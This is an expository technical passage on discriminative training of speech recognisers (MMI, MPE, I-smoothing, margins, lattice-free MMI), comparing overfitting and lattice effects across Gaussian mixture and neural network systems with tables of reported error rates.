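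If they are right, discriminative training should bring no benefit on speech without dependence, and the benefit should appear as the dependence returns. Ravuri (2015), in *Large-Margin Structured Prediction Extensions of Neural Networks for Automatic Speech Recognition*, ran such a test on recordings of meetings. The recogniser took its sound scores from a neural network trained first to classify single frames and then further with MMI, MPE or other criteria. Ravuri resampled the test speech in units of different lengths. Resampling whole states or whole phones keeps the real dependence inside each unit and removes it between units.

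| Unit drawn from the urns | Frame training only | With MMI | With MPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frames | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| States | 5.8% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Phones | 10.4% | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| None (real speech) | 22.5% | 21.0% | 20.8% |

As predicted, MMI and MPE do slightly worse than frame training alone when the frames are independent, but better on real speech, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points respectively.

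The support is weaker than it looks, because an error rate of 1.4% leaves little to improve. MMI removes a nearly constant proportion of the errors: 5% with whole states, 6% with whole phones and 7% on real speech. A method that removed about one error in 16, whatever the cause, would produce much the same table, apart from the top row. Similarly, Ravuri and Wegmann (2016), in *How Neural Network Depth Compensates for HMM Conditional Independence Assumptions*, found that deeper networks helped little when the frames were independent, and helped only as the frames became more dependent. Such tests may therefore show when there is room for improvement, but not what a particular method corrects.

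There is much better evidence that MMI *can* compensate for badly scaled scores, since the experiments on artificial speech introduced this fault deliberately and training repaired it. On real speech, the same repair could help to explain both the early gain and the later deterioration, because it moves means away from the data, which also makes the seed model's lattices less accurate. One way to test this would be to train with MMI on resampled real frames, with κ = 1 and fixed lattices, for 100 iterations. If dependence between frames drives the parameters away from the seed, they should hardly move in this test.

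## Evidence from large recognisers built with Gaussian mixtures

Wegmann's experiments used a model with one Gaussian per state and about 200 frames of training speech per parameter. Working recognisers were much larger and used a Gaussian mixture for each state. A mixture is a weighted sum of several Gaussians, so it can describe a sound that different people produce in different ways. In 2000, Woodland and Povey at Cambridge used MMI to train such recognisers on up to 265 hours of telephone conversations. Their main models had 2 to 12 frames per parameter, so overfitting was a much greater risk.

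Woodland and Povey's system, which used MMI training, had the lowest error rate, 25.4%, in a March 2000 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency. MMI training contributed more to the system than any other change. Woodland and Povey had set out to challenge the view, held by many engineers at the time, that discriminative training could improve small models but not the best large ones.

### Two iterations

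The table gives word error rates in per cent on part of a 1997 test set. The parameter count includes only means and variances.

| Training speech | Gaussians per state | Frames per parameter | Seed | Iteration 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 hours | 12 | 2.2 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 49.9 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| 18 hours | 6 | 4.5 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 50.1 | 50.8 |
| 68 hours | 12 | 4.2 | 46.0 | 43.8 | 43.7 | 44.1 | – |
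| 265 hours | 16 | 12 | 44.4 | 42.4 | 41.8 | – | – |

In the three runs that went further, test error was lowest after two iterations. The 12-Gaussian model trained on 18 hours of speech gained at most 0.7 points, and two iterations later it was worse than its seed. Halving the number of Gaussians raised the gain to 1.7 points, or 1.9 with a weaker language model in training. Training on 68 and 265 hours of speech gave gains of 2.3 and 2.6 points, respectively.

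Overfitting normally becomes milder with more data or fewer parameters, as it did here. Of the two models trained on 18 hours of data, the larger was 0.9 points better after maximum likelihood training but no better after MMI training.

The training recordings fit this reading too. One iteration with 18 hours of speech cut the error on the training set from 24.6% to 16.8%, almost a third, while the test error fell by less than a hundredth of its value. With 68 hours, two iterations cut the training error from 27.4% to 21.2% and the test error from 46.0% to 43.7%. (The training errors are lower to begin with, partly because the language models drew on the transcripts of the training speech, so only the changes are comparable.)

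More data also postponed the deterioration. Povey and Woodland repeated the larger runs in 2001 with smaller updates, setting E to 2. With 68 hours, the error on the 1997 test was again lowest after two iterations, at 43.7%, and had risen to 44.2% after eight. With 265 hours, it was still falling at the fourth iteration, when it reached 41.4%. On a larger test set from 1998, the 68-hour model had an error of 44.3% after both four and eight iterations. The 265-hour model had an error of 42.2% after four iterations, and Povey and Woodland reported 41.8% after eight in a paper the following year, using the same basic set-up.

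### What else differed between the runs

A small model also has more faults for MMI to correct. Povey and Woodland trained recognisers of read newspaper text on 66 hours of the *Wall Street Journal* recordings, the amount Wegmann later used. MMI removed 16% of the errors when each state had one Gaussian, 14% with two, 9% with four and 5.5% with twelve. The single-Gaussian model had nearly 50 frames per parameter, so overfitting is unlikely to explain most of the drop from 16% to 14%. MMI may have less to correct in a model that fits better, as the explanation from wrong model assumptions predicts. The same objection applies to halving the number of Gaussians in the 18-hour experiment.

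The training sets also differ in source. The 18-hour set came entirely from a collection called Switchboard, but half of the test conversations came from another, Call Home. The larger training sets included some Call Home speech, though it made up only about 5% of the conversation sides in the 265-hour set.

This imbalance inflates the gain from MMI with 265 hours. When Woodland and Povey gave the Call Home recordings three times their normal weight, the maximum likelihood model improved by 0.7 points on the 1997 test, while the MMI model was almost unchanged (41.9% instead of 41.8%). They suggest that MMI already puts extra weight on poorly recognised speech. Measured against this better maximum likelihood model, the gain from MMI is 1.8 points, less than the 2.3 points with 68 hours. The steady growth of the gain from 18 to 265 hours is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

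The number of states also doubled between the 18-hour and the larger models, and the 1997 test contains only 20 conversation sides, so differences of a few tenths are unreliable. The large gap between training and test gains and the later turning point with more data are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that overfitting is at least a large part of the problem.

### Keeping more rivals in play

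Woodland and Povey credited much of their success to two changes that bring more competing transcriptions into each update. One is acoustic scaling, which raises the acoustic likelihood to the power 1/κ instead of raising the language model probability to the power κ. The next table compares test errors under the two methods for the 12-Gaussian model with 18 hours of speech.

| | Seed | Iteration 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
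|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic scores scaled down | 50.6 | 50.2 | 49.9 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Language model scaled up | 50.6 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 51.4 | – |

With the language model scaled up, MMI never helped. Test error rose from the first iteration.

Acoustic scaling gives competing word sequences a larger share of the denominator, so an utterance that the recogniser got right by a modest margin still affects the parameters. Without it, training would concentrate on the recogniser's errors. An average of 8.2 states per frame had a posterior probability above 0.01 with acoustic scaling, compared with only 1.6 with language model scaling.

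The other change is to train with a weaker language model than the one used for recognition, an idea that Woodland and Povey took from Schlüter and colleagues. A strong language model can distinguish between many words without the acoustic model. When training uses unigram probabilities instead, the acoustic model has to learn more of these distinctions. The benefit was small with acoustic scaling and larger without it.

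The two changes matter most for large models. On the newspaper task, the 12-Gaussian model gained 5.5% with both changes and about 2% with neither. Povey and Woodland report that, on telephone speech, MMI did not improve the most complex models without the two changes.

Using a weak language model in the criterion helps a little, even though it makes the criterion less like the task: the criterion assumes a unigram model, while the recogniser will use a trigram model on new speech. This suggests that a mismatch between criterion and task is not the main difficulty. The weak model presumably helps because it allows more varied competing transcriptions, which make it harder to fit accidents of the training sample.

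The evidence from acoustic scaling is more ambiguous, because scaling both supplies more rivals and corrects the overconfidence that comes from treating neighbouring frames as independent. Training errors for the run with language model scaling would help to separate these effects, but Woodland and Povey report only test errors for that run.

### Why new lattices did not help

Wegmann found that rebuilding the lattices before every iteration prevented the rise in test error. Woodland and Povey had tried something similar ten years earlier. After one MMI iteration on the 18-hour set, they recognised the training speech again and built new lattices. The new lattices contained the right words more often, with a lattice word error rate of 3.2% instead of 6.2%, but they were no better for the following iterations. Woodland and Povey therefore went back to the original lattices for all their later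 work.

The two results are compatible if new lattices matter only once the model has moved far from its seed. Wegmann's runs support this, since new and old lattices gave practically the same test error for about nine iterations. Woodland and Povey generated new lattices after one iteration. Their models' parameters had also moved very little by the time performance peaked. In an MMI model trained on 68 hours of speech, at about its best error rate, 90% of the means were within a quarter of a standard deviation of their maximum likelihood values.

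A 2002 experiment by Povey and Woodland tests more directly whether training exploited rivals missing from the lattices. They measured errors on two hours of training speech, both in a full decode and on the best path through the stored lattices, with a bigram language model in each case. If training had exploited missing rivals, the full decode should have more errors.

| | Full decode | Stored lattices |
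|---|---|---|
| 68 hours, seed | 26.3% | 26.0% |
| 68 hours, 4 iterations of MMI | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| 265 hours, seed | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| 265 hours, 8 iterations of MMI | 23.2% | 23.7% |

After MMI training, the full decode is slightly better. The updated models sometimes find words outside the lattices, and these are more often right than wrong, so the lattices of the large recognisers were evidently still good enough at this stage. In Wegmann's run with fixed lattices, by contrast, the full decode was already 2.2 points worse after 10 iterations.

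However, Povey and Woodland tested these models when they were at or near their best. The table doesn't include a full decode of the training speech from the point where test error was clearly rising. Nobody appears to have trained a large recogniser for dozens of iterations with fresh lattices, which is the experiment that would settle the matter.

The reconciliation casts doubt on Wegmann's broader claim that out-of-date lattices explain everything earlier researchers had called over-training. Test error in the 18-hour and 68-hour runs began to rise at the third iteration. If lattices go out of date only after the model has changed a lot, something else probably caused that early rise.

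Zheng and colleagues found similar evidence on a small task, recognising words spelled out over the telephone. Any letter could follow any other, both in recognition and in collecting the denominator statistics, so there was apparently no stored list of rivals to go out of date. With the standard update, the letter error rate fell from 11.14% to 9.04% in four iterations and then rose to 9.11%. With their own variant, it fell to 8.80% in three iterations and rose to 9.65% in the fourth. The criterion was still increasing in both cases. The first rise in error is too small to mean much, but the second is substantial. Zheng and colleagues diagnosed overfitting, and noted that part of the training speech came from a different collection than the test speech.

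### Mixing in maximum likelihood

Woodland and Povey tried making the updates smaller by increasing E from about 2 to 6 during training. The criterion ended at a lower value and the risk of over-training fell, so the choice of stopping point mattered less. But they thought this did not fix the underlying problem, which was that raising the criterion beyond a certain point makes test accuracy worse.

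They therefore changed the criterion, using a form of the H-criterion, which Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had proposed in 1988. It is a weighted average of the MMI and maximum likelihood criteria. Write num for the score of the correct transcriptions and den for the summed score of all those considered. If x is the share of MMI, then apart from constants

x · (log num − log den) + (1 − x) · log num = log num − x · log den

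The mixed criterion is therefore MMI with a smaller weight on the denominator, implemented by multiplying the denominator statistics by x. Setting x to 0 gives maximum likelihood, and setting it to 1 gives MMI.

Suppose an update makes every transcription fit the sound worse, so that both logarithms fall by 10. The MMI criterion stays the same, because it depends only on the difference between them. With x = 0.8, the criterion falls by 2. Training can still move the parameters away from the data, but only if the correct transcriptions gain enough on their rivals to offset this fall.

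This also rules out the runaway growth that Wegmann conjectured. The denominator includes the correct transcription, so log den is at least log num, and the mixed criterion can be no higher than (1 − x) · log num. In a model like Wegmann's, with one Gaussian per state and a floor under the variances, log num falls without limit if the means move infinitely far from the data. The mixed criterion must then fall too, so it cannot keep rising while the parameters diverge. (It could still rise while test error rises, as long as the parameters stay finite.)

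With x = 0.8 and 68 hours of speech, the test error settled at 43.7% by the fifth iteration. This equals the best result of plain MMI, with less need to stop at the right moment. The parameters had also changed less, with 90% of the means within a tenth of a standard deviation of their original values. Povey and Woodland later compared several mixtures after eight iterations:

| Share of MMI | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
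|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the 1997 test | 44.2 | 44.0 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Error on the 1998 test | 44.3 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 44.9 |

The differences are small, and different mixtures did best on the two tests. A pull towards maximum likelihood made long training safer here, but it hardly lowered the best error rate.

Zheng and colleagues found that the best denominator weight was above the MMI value of 1. After one iteration, their spelling recogniser had an error rate of 10.20% with a weight of 1 and 9.86% with a weight of 1.7. At 1.7, a fall of 10 in both logarithms raises the criterion by 7, so training can raise the criterion by making the model describe the sounds worse. With this weight, the error fell fastest but then jumped in the fourth iteration. Giving the rivals more weight evidently helps at first, and it gave the lowest error of all on this task, but it makes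 the results even more sensitive to when training stops.

### I-smoothing

The H-criterion uses the same mixture for every Gaussian, although some Gaussians account for thousands of frames and others for a few dozen. I-smoothing makes the pull towards maximum likelihood depend on the amount of data. Before each update, it adds τ imaginary frames to each Gaussian, with the mean and variance of the real frames that the correct transcriptions assign to it. In the notation used earlier for extended Baum-Welch, the new mean is

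(S_num − S_den + D·μ + τ·μ_ML) / (N_num − N_den + D + τ)

where μ_ML = S_num / N_num is the maximum likelihood estimate. Povey, Gales and colleagues, in *MMI-MAP and MPE-MAP for Acoustic Model Adaptation*, derive the same formula by adding a prior to the criterion, that is, a term that makes parameters near the maximum likelihood estimate more probable from the start.

The following table uses the earlier invented example, with 100 numerator frames and D = 90. It shows how setting τ = 100 changes the new mean, and what happens if all the counts, including D, are ten times as large.

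| | 100 numerator frames | 1,000 numerator frames |
|---|---|---|
| MMI update without smoothing | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| MMI update with τ = 100 | 0.245 | 0.28 |
| Maximum likelihood estimate | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Smoothing moves a Gaussian's mean halfway back to the maximum likelihood estimate when the Gaussian has 100 frames, but only a tenth of the way when it has 1,000. It therefore barely limits the effect of MMI on Gaussians with plenty of data.

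The τ frames change where the steps eventually lead, whereas the D imaginary frames only slow each step down. The τ frames' anchor, μ_ML, can still shift somewhat, because each iteration recomputes it with the current model's assignment of frames to Gaussians.

### Minimum phone error without smoothing

Povey and Woodland introduced I-smoothing together with minimum phone error (MPE) training, which raises the expected number of correct phones, and found that MPE did not work without I-smoothing. They trained a series of models for eight iterations on the 68-hour training set. Their figures for the stored lattices use the unigram language model from training, while those for the full decode use a bigram.

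| | Criterion | Training error, stored lattices | Training error, full decode | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.66 | 41.8% | 26.3% | 46.6% |
| MPE, no smoothing | 0.80 | 28.5% | 25.5% | 50.7% |
| MPE, τ = 25 | 0.81 | 26.2% | 20.0% | 43.1% |
| MPE, τ = 50 | 0.79 | 27.9% | 20.6% | 43.1% |
| MPE, τ = 100 | 0.77 | 29.9% | 21.6% | 43.3% |

Unsmoothed MPE training improved its criterion and, under the conditions used in training, removed about a third of the errors on the training speech. Nearly all of that reduction in errors disappeared in a full decode of the same recordings, and on new speech the model was 4.1 points worse than its seed model.

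The improvement is lost on the *same* recordings, so the problem is a form of objective mismatch, not a failure to generalise to new speakers. It could come from the change of language model, the wider search, or both. Povey and Woodland attribute it to the language model. They are probably right that the search is harmless for the smoothed model with τ = 50, because that model's training error with a bigram was 20.6% in a full decode and 20.7% within the stored lattices. They give no such figures for the unsmoothed model, so out-of-date lattices could still be a cause there.

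The mismatch does not account for the test result, however, because the full decode still improved by 0.8 points on the training speech while it worsened by 4.1 points on the test speech. That divergence looks like overfitting. In Wegmann's collapse, by contrast, the full-decode error on the training speech more than doubled.

Smoothing with τ = 25 lowered the test error by 7.6 points but barely changed the criterion, which ended at 0.81 instead of 0.80. Both models came from the same seed, training speech and lattices. The criterion value is therefore of very little use for judging which of the two is the better recogniser. Smoothing did not work by holding the criterion down, since the criterion ended slightly higher with it.

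MPE probably needs smoothing more than MMI because its statistics are sparser. In MMI, the numerator includes every frame of the training speech, assigned according to the correct transcription. In MPE, a phone contributes to the statistics only to the extent that the transcriptions containing it are better or worse than average, so most occupancies are well below one. Many Gaussians then have little data to keep them near the sounds they are meant to describe, and the frames added by smoothing keep them there. Povey and Woodland estimate that τ = 50 in MPE pulls the Gaussians at least as strongly as τ = 200 in MMI.

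For MMI, smoothing was useful but not essential.

| | Training error, full decode | Training error, stored lattices | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 hours, MMI | 18.6% | 30.1% | 44.3% |
| 68 hours, MMI with τ = 200 | 19.7% | 32.2% | 43.8% |
| 265 hours, MMI | 23.2% | 37.7% | 41.8% |
| 265 hours, MMI with τ = 200 | 22.2% | 35.8% | 41.4% |

With 68 hours of training speech, smoothing raised the training error and lowered the test error, as methods that reduce overfitting usually do. With 265 hours, it lowered both. These changes may not be due to smoothing alone, because the smoothed runs used E = 1 and the others E = 2, which gave the smoothed runs larger steps. The 68-hour runs also differed in length, with six iterations for the smoothed run and four for the other. Both 265-hour runs lasted eight iterations, so the larger steps may explain why the smoothed model fitted its training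 speech better.

These experiments give little support to the idea that MMI's main fault is that it doesn't count errors. Smoothed MPE did have the lowest test error, 43.1% with 68 hours and 40.8% with 265. But in a full decode of the training speech, it made more errors than MMI did. If MPE's advantage came from targeting errors more directly, one would expect that advantage to appear there first. Minimum word error training, which targets words instead of phones, did not improve on MPE. With τ = 25, its test error was 43.3%, against 43.1%.

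### Adding a margin

Another way to keep competing transcriptions influential in training is to raise their scores artificially. *Boosted MMI for model and feature-space discriminative training* (Povey, Kanevsky and colleagues, 2008) raises the likelihood of the paths in the denominator that have more phone errors. *Penalty Function Maximization for Large Margin HMM Training* (Saon and Povey, 2008) uses a closely related method, which multiplies each competing transcription's score by e^(ρH), where H is the number of frames in which its states differ from those of the correct transcription. The correct transcription then has to outscore each competitor by a margin that grows with the severity of the competitor's errors.

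For example, a rival that trails the correct transcription by 2 in scaled log score normally has 12% of the total. If it is wrong in ten frames and ρ is 0.2, its score grows by a factor of e² and draws level with that of the correct transcription, so training continues to push the two apart. Recognition of new speech uses the ordinary scores, without this increase.

The benefit of a margin seems to depend on how badly a system overfits. Heigold, Deselaers and colleagues (2008), in *Modified MMI/MPE*, tested margins on strings of German digits, with 5.5 hours of training speech, and on speeches in the European Parliament, with 92 hours. On the digits, where MMI overfitted after a few iterations, the margin lowered the error from 1.88% to 1.72% with one model and from 1.77% to 1.59% with a larger one. On the parliamentary speeches, adding a margin to MPE with a unigram language model lowered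 the error from 11.5% to 11.3% on the final test and changed it by no more than 0.1 points on two other tests. That system had about 900,000 Gaussians, or nearly 10,000 per hour of speech, almost five times the rate in Woodland and Povey's most overfitted model. Yet there was only a small gap between MPE's reduction in errors on the training speech, 5.6%, and on the final test, 4.2%. The Gaussians shared a single set of variances, which removes about half of the parameters, but the comparison still suggests that the number of Gaussians per hour is a poor guide to overfitting when the training methods differ.

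Heigold and colleagues also argue that an older remedy, the weak language model, approximates a margin because it removes some of the correct transcription's advantage over competing ones. I-smoothing, another older remedy, complements this by keeping the parameters near a sensible starting point. This would explain why the margin added so little to a system that already had both.

Saon and Povey made ρ part of the criterion. A larger ρ can only increase the denominator, so maximising the plain criterion over ρ would always give ρ = 0, which is ordinary MMI. So they added a term that rewards a larger margin. The criterion then peaked at roughly the values of ρ that gave the lowest word error rates, around 0.2, both for English broadcast news with 50 hours of training speech and for Arabic with 1,400 hours. On one English test the word error rate was 25.3% with maximum likelihood, 22.2% with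 MMI, 21.9% with MPE and 21.2% with the margin.

So a number computed on training data can sometimes identify the best setting for new speech. But Saon and Povey used it to choose between margins after a fixed four iterations, which is much easier than deciding how long to train. They also applied I-smoothing towards the previous iteration's model instead of the maximum likelihood estimate. Like the D imaginary frames, this limits each step but not the total distance from the seed, so it would offer little protection in a run of 100 iterations.

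## Evidence from neural network recognisers

When neural networks replaced Gaussian mixtures for scoring sounds in speech recognisers, engineers at first kept the MMI criterion and the stored lattices. A network has no Gaussian means that can drift away from the data, and engineers train it by gradient descent instead of extended Baum-Welch. If a network's test error still rises while the criterion improves, the problem does not require Gaussians or their update formula.

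### How a network replaces the Gaussians

For each frame, the network takes the numbers of that frame and a few neighbouring ones, combines them in several layers of weighted sums, and returns a probability for every HMM state. The recogniser needs the reverse, the probability of the frame given the state, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

log p(yₜ | s) = log P(s | yₜ) − log P(s) + constant

P(s) is the state's share of the training frames. The constant is the same for all states, so the recogniser can omit it. The HMM, the dictionary and the language model do not change.

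The network is first trained frame by frame. An existing recogniser aligns the training speech with its transcriptions, which labels every frame with a state. Gradient descent then raises the log probability that the network gives to the labelled states (the cross-entropy criterion). Veselý, Ghoshal and colleagues (2013) point out in *Sequence-discriminative training of deep neural networks* that this is the same as maximising mutual information one frame at a time. The rivals are the other states, and the network scores all of them, so the set of rivals does not have to be approximated.

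The larger network had about 40 million weights and 8,859 output states. It was trained on 300 hours of telephone speech, or 108 million frames. That is fewer than three frames per weight, so the network could easily overfit. After frame-level training alone, its word error rate was 20.0% on a test set from 2000, compared with 25.8% for a Gaussian mixture system trained with boosted MMI.

Sequence training, which uses a criterion for whole utterances such as MMI or MPE, comes next. The frame-trained network is the seed model and also builds the lattices. If aₜ(s) is the network's raw score for state s at frame t, before it turns the scores into probabilities, then for one utterance

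∂F/∂aₜ(s) = (1/κ) · [ γₛ^num(t) − γₛ^den(t) ]

This is the same difference between occupancies as in Gaussian training, but here it moves raw scores up or down instead of shifting means.

### Runaway silence

The difference between a state's numerator and denominator occupancies normally shrinks to zero as the correct transcription gains posterior probability, but only if the transcription's states also appear in the denominator. If the speaker pauses between two words and the lattice contains the words but not the pause, silence has a numerator occupancy of 1 and a denominator occupancy of 0 in the frames of the pause. The difference stays at 1 however certain the network is, so every pass through the data raises the silence score. Eventually the recogniser mistakes speech for silence and deletes words.

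In *Error Back Propagation For Sequence Training Of Context-Dependent Deep Networks*, Su, Li and colleagues (2013) called such models "runaway" and traced them to sparse lattices. *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training*, a textbook chapter that draws on their experiments, reports that even the largest practical lattices contain only about 3% of the states.

One remedy is to add artificial silence arcs to the lattice. The denominator occupancy of silence then grows with its score, so training gradually stops raising that score. The other is frame smoothing, which trains on a weighted sum of the sequence criterion and the frame-level criterion, typically with four to ten times as much weight on the sequence criterion. Like I-smoothing, it pulls the model back towards an older and safer criterion, but it also compensates for states missing from the lattice. Every state competes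 in every frame under the frame-level criterion, so a state that the lattice omits can't gain a high score without penalty.

Frame smoothing lowered the word error rate by 0.6 percentage points (4% relative). Penalising large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, did not help.

Su and colleagues also varied which model built the lattices. The table gives word error rates after sequence training. The realigned network is the first network after further frame training, using labels it had produced itself.

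| Lattices built by | First network as seed (16.2%) | Realigned network as seed (15.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture system | 15.8% | – |
| First network | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Realigned network | – | 13.5% |

With the same seed, criterion and training speech, lattices from the Gaussian system gave a gain of 0.4 points, and lattices from the network itself gave 2.1 points. A lattice that reflects another model's mistakes is evidently a poor source of competing hypotheses. But a network changes far less over a few passes of training than it differs from a Gaussian system, and choosing between lattices from two successive networks changed the result by only 0.2 points.

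The textbook chapter blames overfitting as well as the lattices. Even after engineers had repaired the lattices, the sequence criterion could keep improving while the network's accuracy on single frames fell sharply. The chapter's explanation is that there are vastly more possible sequences than possible frames, so a training set covers the sequences less well. Falling frame accuracy is weak evidence of overfitting, though, because the dictionary and language model can correct many wrong frames, and frame accuracy matters less for a network trained to work with them.

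### Two per cent of the frames

Veselý and colleagues used 110 hours of speech and a smaller network for their detailed comparisons. With plain MMI, test error began to rise after two iterations, which they called overfitting. They then found odd values of the criterion and its gradient in utterances whose correct transcription was missing from the lattice. Of the affected frames, 78% were in stretches of less than half a second, but these frames have unusually large gradients because the denominator occupancy of the correct state is zero.

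Frame rejection leaves such frames out of the gradient. This removed 2.5% of the training data and made training stable over all eight iterations.

Removing data should not reduce overfitting caused by too little data, so most of this "overfitting" was apparently something else, though the cause is harder to identify. Veselý and colleagues list three reasons why the correct words may be missing from the lattice: the search dropped them, the recording fits the model badly, or the transcription is wrong. The first is a fault in the lattice, but in the other two cases training was adjusting the model to fit a few bad examples, which is close to overfitting. Nearly all of the improvement came on the Call Home conversations, which differ more from the training speech.

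They also rebuilt the lattices after the first iteration, which gave a small gain, but rebuilding them again after the second gave none. Experience with Gaussian mixtures was much the same, and because the runs were so short, this does not contradict Wegmann's result.

The choice of criterion made little difference on the full 300 hours:

| Word error rate | 2000 test | 2001 test |
|---|---|---|
| Frame training only | 20.0% | 19.8% |
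| MMI | 18.8% | 18.4% |
| Boosted MMI | 18.7% | 18.3% |
| MPE | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| State-level minimum Bayes risk | 18.4% | 18.0% |

State-level minimum Bayes risk resembles MPE but counts correct states instead of correct phones. The criteria that count errors beat MMI on both tests, but by at most 0.4 points, while MMI gains 1.2 to 1.4 points over frame training. On the 110-hour set, realigning the speech and repeating the frame training achieved about half of MMI's gain, so part of that gain does not come from training on sequences.

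### When the lattice contains the wrong rivals

Wiesler, Golik and colleagues (2015) had more difficulty in *Investigations on Sequence Training of Neural Networks*. They used fixed lattices to train on 50 hours of broadcast conversations, and their first models deteriorated badly. To find out why, they trained only the output layer of a network with a single hidden layer, but test error still rose quickly under both MMI and MPE. MMI improved on the frame-trained network only when they used frame rejection and frame smoothing together.

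The choice of optimiser affected how soon the error began to rise. Ordinary gradient descent updates the model after every utterance, so the lattices soon stop matching the model. Wiesler and colleagues also tried Rprop, which updates the model only after a whole batch of data. With Rprop and no smoothing, a deeper network improved for two passes, reaching a test error of 24.3%, before its error rose. Frame training gave 24.6%, and MPE with smoothing gave 23.3%.

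They found a second problem that smoothing did not fix. Their phone set included a "garbage" model for broken-off words, such as the first half of "nat- natural". With a unigram language model, pronunciations that used the garbage model filled the lattices. Training therefore focused on distinguishing real speech from garbage, although the recogniser's dictionary did not use the garbage model. MPE gave no improvement until they removed the garbage model from the lattices. Test error then fell from 28.5% to 27.4%, and to 26.8% with lattices built from a 4-gram language model. Those lattices also contained fewer short words like "I" and "um".

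More speech would not have corrected this, because its lattices would have been full of garbage too. The result also reverses the advice from Gaussian systems that a weak language model is best for training. A weak model brings in more rivals, but they help only if the recogniser might really choose them.

### A worse criterion and fewer errors

Computing the criterion on held-out speech is another way to distinguish overfitting from objective mismatch. If the criterion improves on that speech but errors do not fall, the criterion itself is misleading.

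*Sequence Training of DNN Acoustic Models with Natural Gradient* (Haider and Woodland, 2018) compares gradient descent with a natural gradient method, which limits how much each step changes the probabilities of transcriptions. Haider and Woodland trained the networks with MPE on 200 hours of BBC programmes.

| | MPE accuracy, training | MPE accuracy, validation | Word error rate, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
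| Frame training only | 81.1% | 69.9% | 41.2% |
| Gradient descent | 86.8% | 76.0% | 38.2% |
| Natural gradient | 86.0% | 75.3% | 37.9% |

Gradient descent reached a better criterion value on both sets but made more word errors. The difference is small, but Haider and Woodland found it statistically significant, and it persisted on a separate evaluation set. They decoded the validation speech with the same weak language model they had used in training, so a change of language model cannot explain the difference. It could arise because the criterion counts phones instead of words, or because it counts them only along the paths in a lattice.

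The result concerns only the last fraction of a percentage point in word error rate. Moving from frame training to sequence training greatly improved both the criterion and the word error rate.

### MMI without lattices

If fixed lattices are the only problem, MMI training without them should need no special protection. *Purely sequence-trained neural networks for ASR based on lattice-free MMI* (Povey, Peddinti and colleagues, 2016) removes the stored lattices of rival transcriptions by making the denominator small enough to sum in full at every update.

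A language model over phones, in which each phone depends on up to three before it, replaces the one over words. It allows only three-phone sequences that occur in the training data, which keeps it compact. Combining this model with the HMMs of the phones gives a single denominator graph that is used for every utterance. For 300 hours of telephone speech, the graph has about 24,000 states and 220,000 transitions.

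The program then goes through the utterance frame by frame. For each state in the graph, it keeps the summed score of all paths that reach that state at that frame. To advance one frame, it multiplies each state's score by the probability of each outgoing transition and by the network's score for that transition, then adds up the results arriving at each state. After the last frame, the total over all states is the denominator. A similar backward pass gives the occupancies.

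Three changes make this practical on a graphics processor. The network produces scores every 30 milliseconds instead of every 10, a phone can be as short as one 30-millisecond step, and training uses pieces of speech about 1.5 seconds long. Each piece has 50 steps, so the forward pass needs about 11 million small calculations to cover every path in the graph.

The numerator still allows each phone to occur only within about 50 milliseconds of where an older Gaussian system had placed it, and the phone language model is only a substitute for the real one. But the sum over rivals is exact for this graph and always uses the current network, so no rival in the graph can gain probability without affecting the criterion. The network also needs no frame-trained seed and starts from random weights.

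Povey and colleagues nevertheless describe overfitting as a problem and use three regularisers, that is, additions to training meant to reduce it:

- a second output layer, trained with the frame-level criterion, which shares most of the network's weights
- a penalty on the squared size of the network's outputs
- a "leaky" HMM, which lets a path jump from any state to any other with a small probability, so that the graph gradually forgets earlier context

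| Regularisers | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16.8% |
| Leaky HMM | 16.4% |
| Frame-level output | 15.9% |
| Output penalty | 15.9% |
| Frame-level output and output penalty | 15.7% |
| All three | 15.6% |

Together they removed 7% of the errors, and either of the two stronger ones alone achieved three quarters of that reduction. Something other than out-of-date rivals was therefore reducing accuracy. The network sizes suggest that overfitting was at least part of the cause. The best networks for lattice-free MMI had 10 to 11 million weights, while those for frame training had 16.6 million.

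Povey and colleagues report only final test errors, so their table does not prove that the regularisers work by reducing overfitting. The output penalty would also help with the other weakness of MMI, which is that the criterion may have no maximum at finite scores. The leaky HMM adds competing sequences that the phone model would rule out, so it changes the criterion as well as restraining the network. Error curves for the training speech, with and without the regularisers, would have distinguished these effects.

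Overfitting should also matter less with more data, and a later comparison gives a mixed answer. Weng and Yu (2018), in *A Comparison of Lattice-Free Discriminative Training Criteria*, added the margin of boosted MMI to lattice-free training. It lowered the word error rate from 14.2% to 13.6% with 300 hours of speech and from 12.0% to 11.3% with 2,100 hours. In Gaussian systems the margin seemed to help most where overfitting was worst, but here seven times as much data did not reduce its benefit. (The smaller run also used dropout, a regulariser that switches off random parts of the network during training, and the larger one did not, so the two are not quite comparable.)

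### Silence without lattices

Michel, Schlüter and Ney, who found that lattice-free MMI only matched lattice-based MMI, also saw a network classify more and more frames as silence. This happened in lattice-free training when they multiplied the acoustic scores by 0.1, as is usual with lattices, and the word error rate rose to 26.0%. It was 14.7% with a factor of 0.2 and 14.2% with unscaled scores. Their lattice-free method used a full sum over word sequences, so silence was always available in the denominator. In lattice-based training with the usual scaling, the share of silence stayed constant.

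Sparse lattices are therefore one cause of runaway silence, but not the only one. Michel and colleagues suspect that silence takes over when nothing fixes the boundaries between words. If they are right, the stored times that did so much damage in Wegmann's long run can also protect a model by limiting where silence can occur.

A criterion that counts errors does not prevent this problem either. Weng and Yu found that lattice-free training with state-level minimum Bayes risk diverged after a few dozen iterations unless they gave correct silence frames very little credit. Training still diverged at 2% of the normal credit, while at 0.1% the network learned silence so poorly that the recogniser inserted too many words. The best setting, 1.3%, gave a word error rate of 15.8%, compared with 14.2% for MMI. Pauses make up a good part of any conversation and are easy to recognise, so a count of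 correct states presumably rewards a model for finding silence everywhere.

### One network from sound to text

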